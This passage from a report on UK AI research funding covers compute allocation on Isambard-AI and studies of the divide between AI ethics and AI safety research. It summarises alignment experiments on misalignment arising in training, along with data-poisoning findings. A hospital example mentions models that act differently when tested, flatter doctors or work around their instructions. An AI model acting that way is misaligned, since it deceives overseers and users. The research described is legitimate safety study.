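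Under the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), the notice for the AI for Science call, assessors were to weigh "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations". This criterion covers how applicants would conduct their project, whatever its topic, so a fusion team could meet it as easily as any other.

Safety researchers can still get access. A study of fairness in medical scans could count as medical research, and an alignment project might count as fundamental AI research. Hindley said that the AIRR was "not about advancing specific areas", which is true of Gateway. But the largest Gateway award is equivalent to running about five chips continuously for three months. The largest Open Access award is equivalent to running about 160 chips continuously for a year, and applicants had to fit the government's list of sciences. The rules make it easy to try out an idea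 in responsible AI but much harder to test it on a large model.

### What researchers acknowledge

The rules show who may use the machines, but the best public source on who actually uses them is the acknowledgements in research papers, where scientists thank whoever gave them money or equipment.

The clearest example comes from Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded alignment group. Its researchers were interested in how language models can learn bad habits during training. Companies first train a model on an enormous body of text, then on narrower data to make it a useful assistant. If the narrower data teaches the model to give reckless medical advice, for instance, the model may start to misbehave in unrelated conversations too.

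O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare a model so that it would keep the good habits and leave the bad ones behind:

1. They added a made-up word to the vocabulary of an openly available Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
2. They trained it on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly in a special mode, named by the new word, and behave well otherwise.
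3. They trained it to give dangerous advice on money, health and extreme sports, while telling it that it was in the special mode. In some versions the answers also had a harmless quirk, such as being in German.
4. They tested it without the word.

The preparation reduced the model's rate of risky advice to 21%, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The harmless quirks carried over, some less strongly than others.

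The researchers acknowledge that the method had limited success as a safety measure. A simpler technique, telling the model during the harmful training that it is a dangerous assistant, reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests. The new method was ineffective on a smaller model and had mixed results on a larger one. It also did not fully contain the risky behaviour. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine" mode, using the ordinary English word, raised its rate of risky advice to 51%.

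The experiment involved retraining the whole model, which nobody could do through a chatbot's website. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that AISI had made the work possible by giving them access to Isambard-AI. AISI therefore uses its share partly as a kind of grant of computing time, which does not appear in lists of awards like the Alignment Project's. However, one of the seven authors works at AISI, so this may be closer to help for a joint project than a grant to outsiders.

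Two other AISI projects came up on the Bristol podcast. One appears to be the work published in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which shares a co-author, David Demitri Africa of AISI, with the inoculation study. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much the training text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

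The other project, by AISI, Anthropic and the EPSRC-funded Alan Turing Institute, was on data poisoning, which means planting harmful documents in the text a model learns from. A few hundred documents were enough to poison a model. The project connected the two channels through a shared machine, though nothing suggests that EPSRC arranged this.

Responsible AI researchers also use Isambard-AI. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) studied models that generate artificial medical scans, which hospitals might share instead of real patients' scans. They hid small artificial marks in a few training images and looked for them in the output. Ideally, a mark would appear in new images. If the model copied the whole training image along with the mark, it could expose a patient. If the mark disappeared, the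 model might also be erasing signs of rare conditions.

In one test on chest X-rays, the researchers added the same mark to 20 training images that had unusual written reports. The model produced 195 images with the mark, and 180 of them were copies of training images. When the reports used common wording, the mark never appeared. The marks are stand-ins for real medical features, so the risk to actual patients could be higher or lower.

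This is responsible AI research, but Dombrowski and Kainz do not thank EPSRC or RAI UK among their funders. Their money came from European and German sources, and they also used a supercomputer in Erlangen. An earlier project at Bristol, *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias* (2024), began with a small university grant and then got time on the first phase of Isambard-AI. Fairness research does get time on Isambard-AI, but neither project's acknowledgements show a link to the research councils' responsible AI programmes.

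### The missing figure

Acknowledgements in papers are a patchy record of who used the supercomputers. They would omit failed projects and AISI's confidential tests of unreleased models. Many researchers also use a standard sentence that names the machine's funders but not the route by which they got their hours. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026), a drug-discovery paper, does, however, acknowledge a project code with the letters "GW", which presumably stand for Gateway. If every paper included such a code, outsiders could begin to count how much published safety work came through each route.

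There seems to be no public figure for the size of AISI's share. In the roadmap's allocation rules, the UK government guaranteed AISI dedicated capacity without giving a percentage or a number of hours. Slides from an STFC (2024) workshop list the institute alongside the government's allocation schemes and the shares of two Bristol organisations, again without a number. AISI might control a tenth of Isambard-AI or much less, and it might be using its full share or leaving some idle.

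## How far responsible AI research and catastrophic-risk research are apart

Grants and computing time show what the two channels support, but not how much the researchers have in common. Researchers in the two fields may ask different questions, use different methods, write papers with different people, ignore each other's work, or depend on different funders, and any of these can be true without the others. For example, two teams could use the same tool for looking inside a model and never cite each other, and one professor could take money from both RAI UK and AISI while keeping the projects separate.

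### One model in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a language model that summarises patients' notes and suggests next steps to doctors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted the risks that AI ethics and AI safety researchers study. Applied to the hospital, their categories suggest two quite different test plans:

| Concern | A responsible AI team would test | A catastrophic-risk team would test |
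|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups of patients | Whether it behaves well in tests and differently in use |
| Staff | Whether doctors trust it too much or too little | Whether it tells doctors what they want to hear, or works around their instructions |
| Information | Whether a summary could reveal a patient's identity | Whether somebody could get it to help design a biological weapon |
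| Responsibility and control | Whether a patient can challenge a decision, and who answers for it | Whether it pursues goals its designers did not intend |

The responsible AI team needs to work with the hospital's own patients, staff and records, while the catastrophic-risk team mostly doesn't. A model that would help someone make a pathogen would probably do so whichever hospital had bought it, so it makes more sense to test it at the developer before release. This is one practical reason why AISI works with AI companies and RAI UK works with NHS trusts.

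Some problems would interest both teams. If hundreds of hospitals used the same model and it began making the same dosing error in all of them, an ordinary reliability problem could become a very large one. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, written for applicants to its systemic grants, comes close to this case. It covers how to monitor people's reliance on medical and legal chatbots, and what happens if organisations depend on AI that suddenly becomes unavailable.

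### A study of 3,555 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who first posted their study in March 2026, use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for AI ethics and AI safety, so their "AI ethics" is the closest match to what UKRI calls responsible AI. The match is inexact because UKRI also funds work on reliability, much of which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count as safety. Some of the papers they class as safety are about mislabelled data or robots that explore unsafely, rather than catastrophe.

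Gyevnár received funding from the University of Edinburgh, a UKRI doctoral training centre and an institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Kasirzadeh, who also has a post at Google DeepMind, received money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. UKRI and Schmidt Sciences also back AISI's Alignment Project.

For ethics, the researchers took all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. For safety, they extended an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, including preprints, to reach 1,780. They then measured the overlap in several ways:

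1. One author labelled each paper, from its title and abstract, with up to three risks and up to three remedies.
2. An OpenAI model read the full texts and scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it discusses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it joins the two fields' concerns together). A score of 3 or more counted as high.
3. Software compared the wording of the two sets of papers year by year.

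The two scores put 95.4% of papers in a group that the researchers call "disengagement", with low scores on both. Only 163 papers fell outside it:

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Confront the other field without joining the two | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Join the two without discussing the other field's positions | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Do both ("critical bridging") | 1.2% | 2.1% |

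The name "disengagement" is misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as "a deliberate refusal to engage", but papers can get low scores for other reasons. A researcher writing about mislabelled training data, for example, has little reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also told the scoring model not to count borrowing the other field's topics or methods as engagement. The 95.4% figure therefore measures how rarely researchers discuss the other field, and is much weaker evidence of whether they work on similar problems.

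The fields are closer in subject matter. Even among the disengaged papers, 17% of the labels on ethics papers and 28% of those on safety papers came from the other field's list. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they should, what happens when real data differ from training data, and how to stop misuse. The most striking overlap is in work on human values, where both look for ways to find out what people want and make AI systems act on it.

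Other subjects appear almost entirely on one side. Only the ethics papers dealt with racial disparity, facial recognition or people's ability to appeal against an automated decision, and only the safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk or hidden "backdoor" attacks. About 20% of disengaged papers proposed technical work on making models robust as a remedy, but none of the 59 bridging papers did.

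The wording of safety and ethics papers has become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. The two fields may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may simply be making all scientific prose sound the same.

### Whether the choice of laboratories matters

The two sets of papers are not directly comparable. The ethics set is everything that two conferences published, while the safety set depends partly on a list of laboratories, including AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The researchers used this list because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, but laboratories known for safety may employ the people with the least contact with ethics. The researchers also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place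 to look for links between the two fields. Both choices could make the gap look wider than it is.

About 96% of the ethics papers were disengaged, compared with about 95% of the safety papers. The model scored each paper on its own text, so the list of laboratories can't have affected the ethics figure. The list may have distorted the comparison of topics, but it doesn't explain the main result.

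The model's scoring is a bigger worry. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. That is a reasonable way to settle hard cases, but it means the higher figures are not an independent test of the model's scoring.

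They also checked every paper that the model had first put in one of the three small groups, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it had labelled disengaged. If the model had wrongly labelled 2% of those papers disengaged, it would have missed about 67, which is more than the whole bridging group. The sizes of the small groups are therefore uncertain, but the overall picture would hold even with quite a lot of error.

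### Who writes with whom

A second study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), looked at authors. It started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists followed by a language model to find the 6,442 about safety or ethics. It left out preprints and used no list of laboratories, so it avoids the first study's most obvious weakness.

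They called a paper "pure" if it matched keywords from only one field, and "mixed" otherwise. About 9.5% of papers were mixed. They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, and reported that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

The 83.1% figure seems to leave out every author with a mixed record, and those authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller give separate rates of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, which combine to 83.1% if one counts only links between authors without mixed records. The same calculation works for the figures they give after removing the best-connected people. However, a single keyword from the other field was enough to make an author mixed, so the 51% doesn't mean that half the network is working to connect the two fields.

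Authors who publish in only one of the two fields still strongly prefer collaborators from their own field. If they had picked collaborators at random, only about half of their links would have been within one field.

Other results are less dramatic. Of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. About 58% of the shortest routes between the fields pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, but the figure is still 53% when the labels are shuffled. Most of that concentration would exist without any divide, because co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people.

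Both studies found a gap, using different samples and measures. Both also suggest that the gap is wider between people than between topics. Neither examined which funders support which kind of work. Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because they thought co-authorship was better evidence of collaboration.

Neither study gives figures for UK research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include AISI in their list of laboratories, but they don't report separate results for it or for any country. British researchers could be less divided than the others. Caitlin Bentley's work for both RAI UK and AISI suggests this, but one person's work isn't enough to establish it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their labelled data, so someone could test this by adding the authors' countries.

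### Whether Bletchley crowded out present harms

The argument over UK policy began before either study. Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the campaign group Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023) set out the signatories' case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. They complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks, while people were already losing jobs to algorithms or being unfairly profiled when they applied for loans. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, which they did not dismiss.

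Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a similar complaint in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), finding that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that ministers had gone into a "tunnel" of safety and security risks. Ministers had also disbanded two sources of broader advice in 2023, the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

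The peers and the campaigners wanted rather different things, though. The peers' committee wanted more attention to near-term risks, but it was at least as worried about Britain missing commercial opportunities. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in damage, and thought one possible but unlikely within three years. It made this assessment before this year's security incidents in tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

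Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the work was still balanced and only the rhetoric had changed. The committee acknowledged some evidence for this, including UKRI's funding for university research. Donelan (2024), then technology secretary, also described the strategy as balanced in a letter to the committee that May. Ian Hogarth, who chaired AISI, argued instead that national security was urgent and that the government had to deal with it before it could think about opportunities.

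McLean has the stronger case on research money, because RAI UK had its award before the summit and kept it afterwards. The critics have a stronger case on ministers' attention and on who got to advise them. No one knows whether responsible AI would have received more money without the summit.

### Neglect in the other direction

It is hard to find anyone prominent who has directly made the opposite complaint, that the research councils neglect catastrophic risk. The closest remark came from Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, at the launch of the Alignment Project. He called alignment "one of the most urgent and under‑resourced challenges of our time", according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), but he was talking about the whole world and did not mention the councils.

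UKRI can reply that it backed the fund Irving was launching. That shows it hasn't neglected alignment entirely, but it is a weaker answer to the criticism that UKRI gives alignment too little, because the size of its contribution isn't public.

### Splitting the work

Peter Kyle is the clearest defender of keeping the two kinds of research separate. On the day he told Parliament about AISI's new name, he also wrote a blunter letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", because other parts of his department were handling them, and that the public expected this of such a body.

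Keeping the two fields separate has some merit. A team that is good at testing whether a model can help a hacker is not necessarily good at finding out why a clinic's software works badly for older patients. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more links between the fields, but accept that separate communities can pursue their own research without a forced compromise diluting it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the split, telling Fortune (2025) that the narrower approach risked "leaving a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Kyle insisted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that AISI's work "won't change".

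Birtwistle's objection is hard to dismiss, because a division of labour only works if somebody does the other half. Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge as the programme for bias, but a year earlier the Lords committee had described it as worth £400,000, less than 1% of AISI's annual budget. RAI UK would have been a much better example of the other half.

Separating responsible AI from catastrophic-risk research also misses problems that one team's fix causes for the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research which found that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Similarly, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens might also block questions from a doctor treating an infected patient. The safety team could count the filter as a success without learning that it had hindered the doctor.

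### Shared auditing

Auditing is the most promising common ground. The Lords committee called for accredited standards and common auditing methods as the immediate priority for regulation. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that would require a model both to resist attempts to break its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. They also suggest investigating bias with the tools safety researchers use to look inside models.

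Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide some evidence that researchers would be interested. Among the papers outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters from each field dealt with what it takes to support a claim that an AI system is safe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a joint account of what tests can and can't prove is the largest opportunity for the two fields to work together.

Safety and ethics researchers test AI systems differently, so a hospital's model could pass either field's tests and fail the other's. Roytburg and Miller describe the two fields' standards of evidence as almost entirely separate. Safety researchers attack a model to find its worst failures, and one successful attack may be enough to cause alarm. Ethics researchers examine how a system treats people in practice, which usually takes many ordinary cases.

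Responsible AI researchers and catastrophic-risk researchers could share most of what supports their tests: access to the model, records of how people use it, and rules for deciding whether a laboratory result will hold on a hospital ward.
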